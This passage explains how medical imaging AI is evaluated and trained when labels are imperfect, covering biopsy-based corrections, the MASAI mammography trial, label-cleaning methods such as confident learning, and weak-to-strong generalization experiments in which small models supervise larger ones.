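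When doctors biopsy some patients with normal scans, an evaluator can correct for the rest. Take 1,000 men who have a prostate scan. The scan is positive for 300 of them, all have a biopsy, and 150 turn out to have cancer. Of the 700 with a negative scan, 70 have a biopsy, and 7 have cancer. Counting only the biopsied men gives the scan a sensitivity of 150 out of 157, or 96%. But 7 in 70 is 10%, which implies about 70 cancers among all 700 men with negative scans, so the sensitivity is nearer 150 out of 220, or 68%. In symbols:

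Sensitivity = P₊c₊ / (P₊c₊ + P₋c₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the shares of patients with positive and negative scans, and c₊ and c₋ are the shares of biopsied patients in each group who have the disease. Specificity instead rises from 63 out of 213 (30%) to 630 out of 780 (81%).

The correction assumes that the 70 men were typical of the 700. If doctors chose them because a blood test looked worrying, 10% is too high. Where nobody with a normal scan gets a biopsy, follow-up is the only option, but some patients do not return. Kelly and colleagues replaced most women who had no later screening visit, to make sure that those counted as healthy really were. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who struggled to attend for social or economic reasons.

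### Matching the test to the clinical decision

Screening programmes decide whether to recall each woman, and the clinic that sees her next needs to know where to look. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the AI flagged a quarter of the future interval cancers, but it marked the correct breast in 88% of those cases and the tumour itself in only 58%. It therefore located the tumour in roughly one in seven of all the interval cancers. The other flagged cases still counted as detections, although the flags may have been partly or wholly due to luck or a general impression of risk.

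A model can have good overall sensitivity while finding many harmless tumours and missing dangerous ones, so Kelly's team split the cancers by risk. They counted all invasive tumours and high-grade early ones as higher risk. The AI caught 55% of the higher-risk cancers and the first reader caught 44%. For lower-risk cancers the figures were 53% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Breast screening

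Models have room to improve on people at reading mammograms. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Germany's programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two people read every mammogram.

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) makes the best-known claim, describing an earlier version of Google's system as capable of surpassing human experts. Judged against later biopsies, the system cut the false alarm rate by 5.7 percentage points on American mammograms and 1.2 points on British ones, and the rate of missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The larger American gains came from a test set to which the researchers had added cancers, and American mammograms usually have one reader, while British ones have two.

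Kelly and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale with a newer version of the AI. Its sensitivity was 10 percentage points higher than the first reader's, and its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, the AI flagged about 1.8 more cancers and raised about 9 more false alarms, or about 5 false alarms for each extra cancer. The first reader found 7.5 cancers and raised about 47 false alarms, or about 6 for each cancer.

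The AI did best on women attending screening for the first time. It recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found about as many cancers or slightly more. Readers had no earlier mammograms to compare for these women, and the AI always works without them.

Even with follow-up, archive studies can't show whether acting on the AI's findings would have led to earlier diagnoses. Many of the extra cancers the AI flagged were diagnosed only months or years later. If a clinic had recalled those women at the time, it might have found nothing to biopsy and discharged them.

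Using the system on current patients was also harder than the archive test suggested. Kelly's team ran it silently on 9,266 women at 12 London sites, with a cut-off based on older mammograms. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The team raised the cut-off after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They blame newer mammography machines, stricter human readers and a changing mix of patients.

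### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial avoids the archive problem, because doctors act on the AI's output and the researchers see what happens. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software sorted each mammogram by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk ones, and two read the high-risk ones with the software's marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The trial therefore compares radiologists with and without AI, and can't show how the model would perform alone.

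The trial's results came out in stages, which *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports separately. Among the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, and the difference just missed statistical significance. With all participants included, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

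Those figures count only cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added two years of follow-up. The groups had 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 screened without it (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
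|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers. The reduction could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show only that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, which it narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present such counts as descriptive.

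The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, and most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the sum of those and interval cancers. With AI that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Whether the gain benefits patients therefore depends on how the extra cancers would have developed if left undetected.

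### Lung, prostate and pancreas

The other large comparisons on confirmed disease show how much the result depends on the information radiologists have. Ardila and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning*, trained a model on scans from an American screening trial that had recorded who developed lung cancer. The model had an AUC of 0.944 on 6,716 test cases. When no earlier scan was available, it beat all six radiologists, with a false-positive rate 11 percentage points lower and a false-negative rate 5 percentage points lower. When the radiologists could see an earlier scan, they did as well as the model.

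Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, used biopsies and at least three years of follow-up as the reference standard. On 400 cases, their AI system had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for a group of 62 radiologists. At the same specificity as the radiologists, it found 6.8% more cancers of grade group 2 or above, which usually matter clinically.

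The team then compared the system with the readings that hospitals had made in routine care for 1,000 patients, when radiologists had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. At the same sensitivity, specificity was 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the hospitals, and the study couldn't confirm that the AI was no worse. The AI's lead over readers working alone was measured against an outside standard, so it didn't come from panel wording, as some leads on chest X-rays may. The AI had no such lead over the hospitals' routine readings.

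Radiologists had largely considered it impossible to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without an injected dye, because the tumours hardly stand out. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (2023), Cao, Xia and colleagues had radiologists outline tumours on scans taken with the dye and transferred the outlines to the same patients' scans without it. The network could then learn faint signs that nobody would have labelled on the plain scans.

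On plain scans, the model's sensitivity for the most common type of pancreatic cancer was 34 percentage points higher than the average radiologist's, and its specificity was 6 points higher. Radiologists don't normally look for this cancer on plain scans, so they had little practice. More training wouldn't have helped a model that learned from their plain-scan labels, because those labels would have marked most patients with this cancer as healthy.

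### Macular edema labelled from another scan

Labels from a better instrument can be tested most clearly when the instrument takes a measurement. Macular edema, swelling at the centre of the retina, shows up as thickening on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina in cross-section. OCT is too expensive for most diabetes screening, so graders look at ordinary photographs and use fatty deposits near the centre of the retina as a proxy for swelling.

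Deposits visible in fundus photographs are a poor stand-in for diabetic macular edema. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, cite one study in which only 42% of patients with the deposits had edema on OCT, and another in which a third of the eyes with edema had no such features in the photograph. Graders who use the deposits to identify edema make the same mistakes, and a model trained on their labels would learn the same rule.

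Varadarajan's team labelled 6,039 photographs from a Bangkok eye clinic using OCT scans of the same eyes. Two doctors measured the thickness at the centre of the retina, and 250 micrometres or more counted as edema. The network took only the photographs as input. The researchers tested it on 1,033 further photographs, and then on 990 from an American programme that used a different OCT machine and a different threshold.

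| Test | Who read the photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Model | 85% | 80% |
| Thailand | Three retina specialists | 82–85% | 45–50% |
| United States | Model | 57% | 91% |
| United States | Trained graders | 55% | 79% |

In Thailand, the specialists wrongly suspected edema in about half of the eyes without it, compared with a fifth for the model. When the team set the model to match the specialists' specificity, it detected 96% of the edema cases. The model still did better when the team loosened the specialists' rule about where the deposits had to be.

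The researchers also trained networks on photographs with everything blacked out except a circle around the centre of the retina. A network trained on a circle with a radius of one disc diameter did about as well as one trained on whole photographs. The swelling occurs in this area, so the network probably responds to the disease and not to something specific to the clinic. It might be using slight changes in colour or texture, but the researchers didn't identify them.

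The Thai patients had already been referred to specialists, so edema was far more common among them than in screening. The team included only eyes that had never been treated and excluded eyes with any of several other diseases that affect the same area. Both the model and the graders had lower sensitivity in the American set, which suggests that the change of threshold and machine mattered a good deal.

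This is strong evidence that a model can beat specialists at reading a photograph, but not that it surpassed its labelers, because they were looking at OCT scans, which were better images. The model didn't need errors in the labels to cancel out. The photograph contained information that the specialists' rule ignored, and the network learned to use it from the OCT labels.

### Knee X-rays labelled with patients' pain

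Patients can also report outcomes themselves. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* examines a study of knee osteoarthritis, the wearing of the joint, that aimed to reduce a health disparity. Black patients in the United States report worse knee pain than white patients with the same grade from radiologists. Either the pain comes partly from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade misses something inside it. The standard grade, from 0 to 4, dates from the 1950s and is based on white British patients.

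The researchers trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray, using 25,049 observations from 2,877 people. They tested it on another 1,295 people. To see how much of the racial gap a measure of severity accounts for, they fitted

pain = a + b × severity + c × group

where group records whether the patient is Black. The number c is the gap in pain that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad by that measure.

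| Measure of severity | Remaining gap (points out of 100) | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The network therefore found something in the X-rays that is related to pain, missing from the grade, and more common in Black patients. The researchers checked whether it had merely learned to recognise race. Its predictions still tracked pain better than the radiologists' grade did within each racial group.

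The racial mix of the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did, while networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade.

Pain is a very noisy label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, and the radiologists' grade explained 10%. Much of the remaining variation comes from things the X-ray doesn't show, so it behaves like random error during training, and a large dataset averages it out. Pain is a much worse measure of joint damage than any radiologist's reading, but it is useful here because its errors differ from the radiologists'.

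If hospitals used the network to judge severity, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. But the study couldn't observe whether those patients would benefit from surgery. All the X-rays came from one American research project, and the researchers couldn't identify which features the network uses.

### What outcomes cannot settle

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the patient. Detecting one is overdiagnosis, but a biopsy can't show this because the tumour is cancer, so each one a model detects raises its sensitivity.

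The MASAI figures don't show whether the extra cancers found with AI support would ever have caused harm. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. They might have turned up at a later screening, at a more advanced stage, or never. The European panel argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues' results support that view, since sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts, which doctors more often suspect of being harmless. If the AI was catching cancers early, the women in that group should have fewer cancers at their next few screenings. Comparing deaths would give stronger evidence, but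 would take many more years and probably many more women.

Disease can also be present without causing symptoms. A man with a slow-growing prostate tumour may feel well throughout three years of follow-up. If he never has a biopsy, he counts as healthy, and a model's flag counts as a false positive. The same flag would count as correct if a biopsy had found the tumour. Longer follow-up finds more of these cases, but it also includes tumours that began after the scan.

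Treatment changes outcomes, so a model trained on outcomes can rate the more dangerous scan pattern as the safer one. Suppose 40% of patients with pattern A would die without treatment, and 20% of those with pattern B. Doctors recognise the danger of A and treat everyone who has it, which cuts that group's death rate to 10%. Patients with B get no treatment, so 20% of them die. A model trained on these deaths would rate B as twice as dangerous as A, and a hospital that used it to allocate treatment would take treatment away from patients with A, who need it most.

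Treatment may have affected Wulczyn and colleagues' comparison of a Gleason grading model with pathology reports. Doctors had used the grades in the reports to decide which men got further treatment. If the treatment worked, some men survived because their high grades led to treatment, which would make the grades look less accurate. Doctors had not used the model's scores, so this effect would have been smaller for the model.

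Outcome labels also reflect unequal access to care, because many of them record what the health system did for a patient. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm for allocating health resources, in which judging patients by their health costs could put Black patients at a disadvantage. People who get less care cost less, so they look healthier than they are. Knee surgery would have been a similarly bad label, because Black patients in the knee data had about 0.78 times the odds of having it. A network trained to predict surgery would have learned to rate their need for it as lower.

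## Using the model's disagreements to find wrong labels

Most patients never have a biopsy or years of follow-up, so most training labels are somebody's reading of an image or a report. Developers can rarely pay experts to read all the images again. But if training has averaged out the labelers' random errors, the model will be right about many images whose label is wrong. The images where the model and the label disagree are therefore a sensible place to look for wrong labels.

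A careful search goes like this:

1. Split the patients into, say, five groups. Train a model on four groups, run it on the fifth, and repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. Rank the images by how strongly the prediction contradicts the label.
3. Send the top of the list to readers who see neither the label nor the prediction, mixed with some images from further down.
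4. Change a label if the readers settle on a different answer.
5. Retrain the model on the corrected labels.
6. Compare the old and new models on a test set that a separate panel has adjudicated.

The first step matters because a network that trained on an image, or on a near copy of it, may have memorised its wrong label. *Machine learning detection of small Strombolian eruptions in noisy multitemporal infrared images*, a study of volcano footage, kept all the frames of one eruption in the same group for this reason. The equivalent in medicine is to keep all of a patient's images together.

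Readers need to be blind to the label and the prediction because anyone who knows that an image has been flagged may look for a reason to change its label. Some teams skip the readers. CheXNeXt's developers let their networks add positive labels automatically, and several PANDA teams had software drop or relabel biopsies whose labels looked wrong. This saves money, but the model is then the only evidence for the change.

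### Turning predictions into a list

The simplest ranking uses the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For an image whose label the model gives probability p, it is

loss = −ln p

A label with a predicted probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0.

In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026) instead record each image's loss on each of eight training passes. The loss on a correct label usually falls steadily, while the loss on a wrong one tends to stay high or jump about. A clustering program then sorts the images into two groups by the shape of their loss curves. Because the network trains on the same images being checked, training has to stop before the network memorises their labels.

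A plain loss ranking has trouble with rare diseases. A network is seldom confident that a rare disease is present, so correct labels for that disease also have a high loss and crowd the top of the list. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, deal with this by giving each answer its own threshold. The threshold t for an answer j is the average probability that the model gives j on the images labelled j:

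t_j = average of p(j) over the images labelled j

An image labelled i counts as a suspected j if the model gives j a probability of at least t_j. If more than one label meets its threshold, the suspected label is the most probable of them.

Suppose the model gives "healthy" an average probability of 0.90 on images labelled healthy, and "diseased" an average of only 0.40 on images labelled diseased. An image labelled healthy with a 0.45 probability of disease is suspect, because 0.45 is above 0.40 and its 0.55 probability of being healthy is far below 0.90. An image labelled diseased with a 0.70 probability of being healthy is not suspect, because 0.70 is below 0.90. Ranking by loss would instead make the second image more suspect, since its loss is 1.20 and the first image's is 0.60.

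The counts also estimate how many labels are wrong, which tells the developer how long the list should be. If C_ij is the number of images labelled i that the method confidently counts as j, and N_i is the number of images labelled i, then

estimated images labelled i that are really j = N_i × C_ij / (sum of C_ik over all answers k)

Suppose 9,000 images are labelled "healthy", and the method confidently counts 4,000 of them as healthy and 200 as diseased. It then estimates that about 430 of the 9,000 are diseased (9,000 × 200 / 4,200).

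Northcutt and colleagues used the method to find several wrong labels in MNIST, a collection of digits that researchers had presumed free of errors. They also prove that, under certain conditions, it finds exactly the wrong labels. One condition is that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true answer, not on the image. This condition fails when labelers overlook a particular sign of disease.

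### What a better list is worth

Suppose a collection has 100,000 images, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the developer can pay for 5,000 new readings. A random selection would include about 500 wrong labels. A selection of images where the model disagrees with the label would include 2,500 if the model is right about half of them. This fivefold advantage grows if the new reader, like the original labels, is right only 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

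| | Random 5,000 | List that is half right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the images read | 500 | 2,500 |
| Wrong labels corrected | 450 | 2,250 |
| Correct labels spoiled | 450 | 250 |
| Wrong labels left in the collection | 10,000 | 8,000 |

If a reader is no better than the original labelers, having them re-read random images won't improve the labels, but having them re-read the images where the model disagrees with the label will. The figures slightly overstate the benefit, because these images are likely to be harder than average and the reader will make more mistakes on them.

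### Active label cleaning

In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) also consider how many new readings each image needs. New readers label an image one after another until one answer has more votes than any other, counting the original label. A correct label on an easy image needs one new reading. A clear mistake needs two, since the first new reader only ties the vote. An ambiguous image can take many readings and still be uncertain.

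They therefore want labels that are both probably wrong and easy to settle. Their score is

score = loss − H, where H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

H is the entropy of the prediction. It is zero when the model gives one answer all the probability and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. Suppose two retinal photographs are labelled "no disease", and the model gives that label a probability of 5% for each. For the first, it gives the other 95% to "moderate". For the second, it gives 50% to "mild" and 45% to "moderate". Both photographs have a loss of 3.0, but subtracting H gives scores of 2.8 and 2.1, so the readers see the first one sooner.

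When there are only two possible answers and each image has one label, the entropy term doesn't change the order of the suspected errors. The score simplifies to p ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the answer opposite to the label, and this always increases with p once p is above one half. This is consistent with Bernhardt and colleagues' results on chest X-rays labelled only for the presence of pneumonia-like opacities, where the term had little effect and they left it out of the simulation.

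The X-ray test used 26,684 images from the NIH collection. Most of the starting labels were the collection's own, which were derived from reports, and a board of radiologists had supplied the correct labels for a later competition. About 12.6% of the starting labels were wrong. When an ordinary network ranked the images for rereading, getting 90% of the labels correct took a third of the readings that random choice needed, and the best gain in the paper is fourfold. A program simulated the readings by drawing each one at random from probabilities based on the radiologists' earlier answers. By the paper's counts, about 1,250 of the 3,352 wrong labels were random flips that the team had added, and random flips are the easiest errors to find.

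### What happened when people checked the flags

Zhang and Shou's team also planted errors, reversing 648 of 10,788 retinal labels that senior ophthalmologists had reviewed. Their method flagged 980 images, and about half of them (488) had reversed labels, as in the worked example. Restoring the correct labels for the flagged images and retraining raised accuracy from 95.93% to 96.50% on 1,400 test photographs, a difference of eight images. The errors it missed were mostly in photographs with small lesions, poor quality or spots on the lens. Real graders go wrong on the same kinds of photographs, so with real errors, probably less than half of the flagged images would be mislabelled.

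Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) studied real labelling errors in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*. They compared a retinopathy model's answers with human graders' labels on 736,083 photographs from a nationwide Chinese screening programme. Two ophthalmologists re-read a random sample of the disagreements without seeing either answer, and a senior colleague settled the cases where they differed.

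The largest recent audit of a public medical set is *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025). It covers 16,577 skin photographs labelled with 114 diagnoses, which the collection's makers took from the captions of online atlases. Medical crowd workers saw each photograph with its diagnosis and judged whether the label was clearly wrong. Because they reviewed the whole collection, not just the photographs a model had flagged, the team could then score several flagging methods. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) similarly audited a benchmark of everyday images that models tend to get wrong, using one annotator who saw no model outputs.

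| Study | Flagged labels checked | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Shou and colleagues, planted errors | 980 | 50% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, label "refer", model "don't refer" | 880 | 64% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, label "don't refer", model "refer" | 2,710 | 5% |
| Gröger and colleagues, best method's top 100 | 100 | at most 35% |
| *Hard or Mislabeled?*, everyday images | 143 | 41% |

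These shares mean little without the error rate of the whole collection. Wang and Han's team estimated that 1.2% of all their labels were wrong, so even the 5% list is several times better than random. In the skin collection, 32% of all labels were wrong, so the top 100 contained hardly more errors than a random 100 would. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.48 there, which is no better than guessing.

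The skin collection has only about 145 photographs per diagnosis, so many of the disagreements are probably the network's mistakes. About a fifth of the photographs are near duplicates, so networks may also have learned wrong labels from copies. The crowd's verdicts are uncertain too, since the majority vote of three dermatologists matched them on only 67% of a sample of 400.

Disagreement among models can also identify images that nobody can read. *Automated detection of poor-quality data* (Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced untrainable data cleansing, which trains several types of network on different parts of the data and has each network vote on every image. The method treats a label as incorrect if nearly all the networks contradict it, and as noisy if the networks split. On 5,856 chest X-rays of children, labelled as pneumonia or normal by several physicians, it found no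 incorrect labels and about 200 noisy ones.

A radiologist then read 100 of the noisy X-rays and 100 others in random order, without seeing the labels or the method's results. The kappa between the radiologist and the original labels was about 0.65 on the ordinary images and 0.05 on the noisy ones. Since about half of each set was labelled pneumonia, that is roughly 82% and 52% agreement. Agreement on the noisy images was therefore close to chance, so the test can't show whether the radiologist or the labels were wrong on them, or what share of the flags were label errors.

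Dakka and colleagues removed the noisy images from the training data and report higher accuracy. But of the 49 noisy images labelled pneumonia, 35 were viral, compared with 13 of the 52 in the other group. Deleting such images disproportionately removes viral cases.

*A loss-based patch label denoising method for improving whole-slide image analysis* (Ashraf, Quiñones Robles and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to remove one kind of wrong label in pathology. Pathologists outline a tumour on a stomach slide, software cuts the slide into small patches, and every patch inside the outline is labelled "malignant", even if it contains only healthy tissue. The method discards patches whose loss is well above the average for their class. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 98.8% when classifying patches as malignant or benign, and from 73.4% to 89.5% with four classes.

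Nobody looked at the discarded patches, and the paper leaves that to future work. The method also seems to have filtered the test patches, in which case part of the gain comes from an easier test. A second experiment, on a public collection of lymph-node images, provides cleaner evidence. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, discarding suspicious patches raised accuracy from 69.3% to 79.7%, more than flipping their labels to correct them did (77.1%).

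### How cleaning can delete the correct labels

All of this assumes that the model is right more often than the label when the two conflict. It fails for sign S, the sign of disease that labelers miss 70% of the time and to which the ideal model gives a score of only 0.3. In a collection of 10,000 images, the loss ranking looks like this:

| Images | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, wrong label | 1,900 | 1.61 |
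| Showing S, correct label ("diseased") | 150 | 1.20 |
| Showing S, wrong label ("healthy") | 350 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary, correct label | 7,600 | 0.22 |

If the developer sends the top 2,050 images for re-reading, 93% of them turn out to be mislabelled, a far higher share than in any of the studies above. But all the flagged images with S are correctly labelled, and the list includes none of the 350 mislabelled images with S.

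Now three new readers, who have the same weaknesses as the original labelers, vote on each flagged image. They correct about 1,702 of the 1,900 ordinary errors, but they also vote "healthy" on 78% of the images with S, which deletes about 118 of the 150 correct labels.

| Labels that are correct | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 77.5% | 93.3% |
| Images showing S | 30% | 6% |

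The collection is much better overall, but the part that was already worst has become worse. After retraining, the model's score for S drops from 0.3 to about 0.06, so a low cut-off of 0.25, which would have caught these patients before, now misses them all. A second round would flag the 32 remaining labels and delete most of them too. The harm occurs even though the readers never saw the model's answers, so blinding doesn't prevent it.

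Confident learning flags the same 2,050 images if half the ordinary images show disease. If only a tenth do, its thresholds stop it from flagging any image with S, which at least does no harm.

Real collections have errors like this. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared the labels for an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, with experts' readings of the X-rays. Most of the disagreement came from what radiologists choose to report, and less from programs misreading the reports. A model that has learned this reporting habit will often agree with the label even when the habit has made the label wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that consistent mistakes may stay undetected. They say their procedure doesn't overturn correct labels if the new readers' answers follow the true distribution, but readers who miss S violate that assumption.

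### Safeguards

The most direct protection is to check a sample of the changed labels against evidence other than another reading, such as follow-up or biopsy results. In the example, the readers change about 1,820 labels. If the developer checks 60 of those patients at random, about four will turn out to have had the disease even though the panel declared them healthy, and all of them will show the same sign. The chance that the sample contains no such patients is about 2%.

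Unflagged images also need checking, because the 350 missed cases are among them. *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* describes such a review, in which two pathologists blindly re-read 1,555 stomach-tissue images chosen at random, without a model's help. Their kappa with the original labels was 0.82, and mistakes were more common in some types of tissue than in others. Reviewing a random sample can expose label errors that the model repeats, as long as the reviewers don't make them too.

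It also helps to count the label changes by scanner, hospital, patient group or visible finding. Random slips on similar images should be spread evenly among labelers. If a group of similar images loses nearly all its "diseased" labels, or if most of the deleted labels came from one doctor, the deleted labels may have been correct, and made by the only doctor who recognised the sign. In the Chinese screening data, laser scars accounted for 42% of the referable cases that graders had missed, and severe short-sightedness for 28% of the healthy eyes they had referred. Instructions about those two features might fix more labels than a longer list of instructions.

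Finally, the people who re-read the images should have more information than the people who labelled them. They should not see the old label, but they can have the patient's history, earlier images, or another scan from the same week, such as the CT used by the radiologist who checked Jang and colleagues' X-rays. A reader who misses S on the X-ray may well see the disease on the CT.

### Don't let a model clean its own test set

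Wrong evaluation labels can make the worse of two models look better. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two models on photographs with 40% of the validation labels wrong, where the errors depended on the image. Measured against the correct labels, the better model was 69.9% accurate and the worse one 65.8%. With the wrong labels included, the worse model scored higher, at 46.5% against 45.9%. Re-reading the most suspicious 10% of the labels restored the right order, though only by a small margin. They recommend cleaning the evaluation labels first and using the rest of the budget on the training labels.

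Re-reading only the labels that a model disagrees with favours that model. Suppose models A and B are each right on 900 of 1,000 test images, and 100 of the labels are wrong, with all these errors independent. Perfect readers re-read every image on which A disagrees with the label. They correct 90 labels but leave the 10 where A made the same mistake as the label. A now scores 91.0% and B 89.2%, although they are equally accurate. If A had learned its mistakes from the people who labelled the test images, far more than 10 wrong labels would remain in its favour.

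Wang and Han's re-reading covered a sample of the disagreements between the model and the graders. After they used this sample to correct the labels, the model's sensitivity rose from 79.6% to 92.1%. Nobody re-read any of the 632,457 photographs that both the model and the graders had passed as healthy. If just 1% of those showed disease that needed referral, the sensitivity would be about 80%, close to its value before the correction. This is plausible, because re-reading a random sample of such agreements in the Thai screening study cut the model's sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

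Removing test images has an even larger effect. Dakka and colleagues also trained a model to predict from photographs of embryos which ones would lead to a pregnancy. Trained on the uncleaned data, it was 59.7% accurate on the original test set and 73.5% accurate on a test set cleaned by their method. They think the second figure is closer to the model's true accuracy, because a healthy embryo can fail for reasons to do with the mother, and they may be partly right. But a method that discards the images networks can't classify will raise the score whether the labels or the networks were wrong.

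If a model chooses which test labels to recheck, Bernhardt and colleagues advise training it only on the test set and never scoring it. This keeps its mistakes separate from those of the models being tested, unless they learned from the same people's labels. For a test set of a couple of thousand images, the size that Krause's specialists handled, having the panel read every image is safer.

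## What the medical case shows about people supervising stronger models

Medical researchers can usually find out whether a model has surpassed its labelers, because a panel of specialists can read a couple of thousand test images. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI considered tasks for which no such panel exists. They expected future AI systems to produce work too complex for people to judge reliably, such as a million lines of intricate code. People rating that work would be like trainees labelling scans for a model that could learn to read them better than any radiologist.

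### The share of the gap recovered

Nobody could test such a system in 2023, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisors. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, score it on a test set, and have it label new examples. This model is the supervisor.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels and score it on the same test.
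3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor. A negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor.

One experiment used everyday photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test photographs right. The student was a simple classifier added to DINO, a much stronger network that had learned from unlabelled images. The student scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the correctly trained student, a PGR of 41.5%.

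In the main experiments, which used language models, students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. When predicting which of several chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10%.

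*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes these gains to complementary knowledge. A student that is 60% accurate can learn from a 70% accurate supervisor and reach 75% because each gets right some cases that the other gets wrong. Averaging out random errors, by contrast, works even for a student that starts with no knowledge of the task.

Burns and colleagues raised the PGR on the language questions by letting the student partly trust itself. They replaced each label with a mixture:

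training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own yes-or-no answer

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method resembles automatic label cleaning and shares its weakness of reinforcing any confident mistakes the student has learned from its supervisor.

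### Why medical studies rarely give a PGR

Studies in which a model beat its human labellers usually don't include a ceiling, meaning the score of a model trained on expert labels. In Mitchell's study, the technicians' brain tumour outlines averaged 6.97 out of 10 and the model's averaged 7.31, but the study had no network trained on neuroradiologists' outlines. Measuring a ceiling requires a full set of the expensive expert labels that the developers were trying to do without.

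The share of the gap recovered can still be given a lower limit, because the ceiling cannot be above the top of the scale. Mitchell's model recovered at least 0.34 / 3.03, or 11%, of the gap. Bulten's Gleason labels had a kappa of 0.853 against the specialists and the model trained on them had 0.918, so it recovered at least 0.065 / 0.147, or 44%. The true shares are probably higher, since even a network trained on perfect labels would make mistakes.

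The measure fails when the labelers have better information than the model. In the German pneumothorax study, the rules used to extract labels from the reports were about 99% accurate, while a network trained on radiologists' diagnoses had an AUC of only 0.934 on the X-rays. The supervisor scored above the ceiling, so the fraction is meaningless. The same problem would arise with the doctors who used OCT scans to label retinal photographs.

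Some medical studies that use a program as the supervisor report all three scores. In one, by Xu and colleagues, the student recovered almost none of the gap on tissue images, where BiomedCLIP's errors were systematic.

### Supervising images from another hospital

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested weak supervisors on unfamiliar images. They compare this to a radiologist who is used to one machine and misreads scans from another. One test used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The supervisor, AlexNet, learned the task on images from some hospitals and then labelled images from another hospital to train a DINO student.

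| Images | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, same source | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61% |
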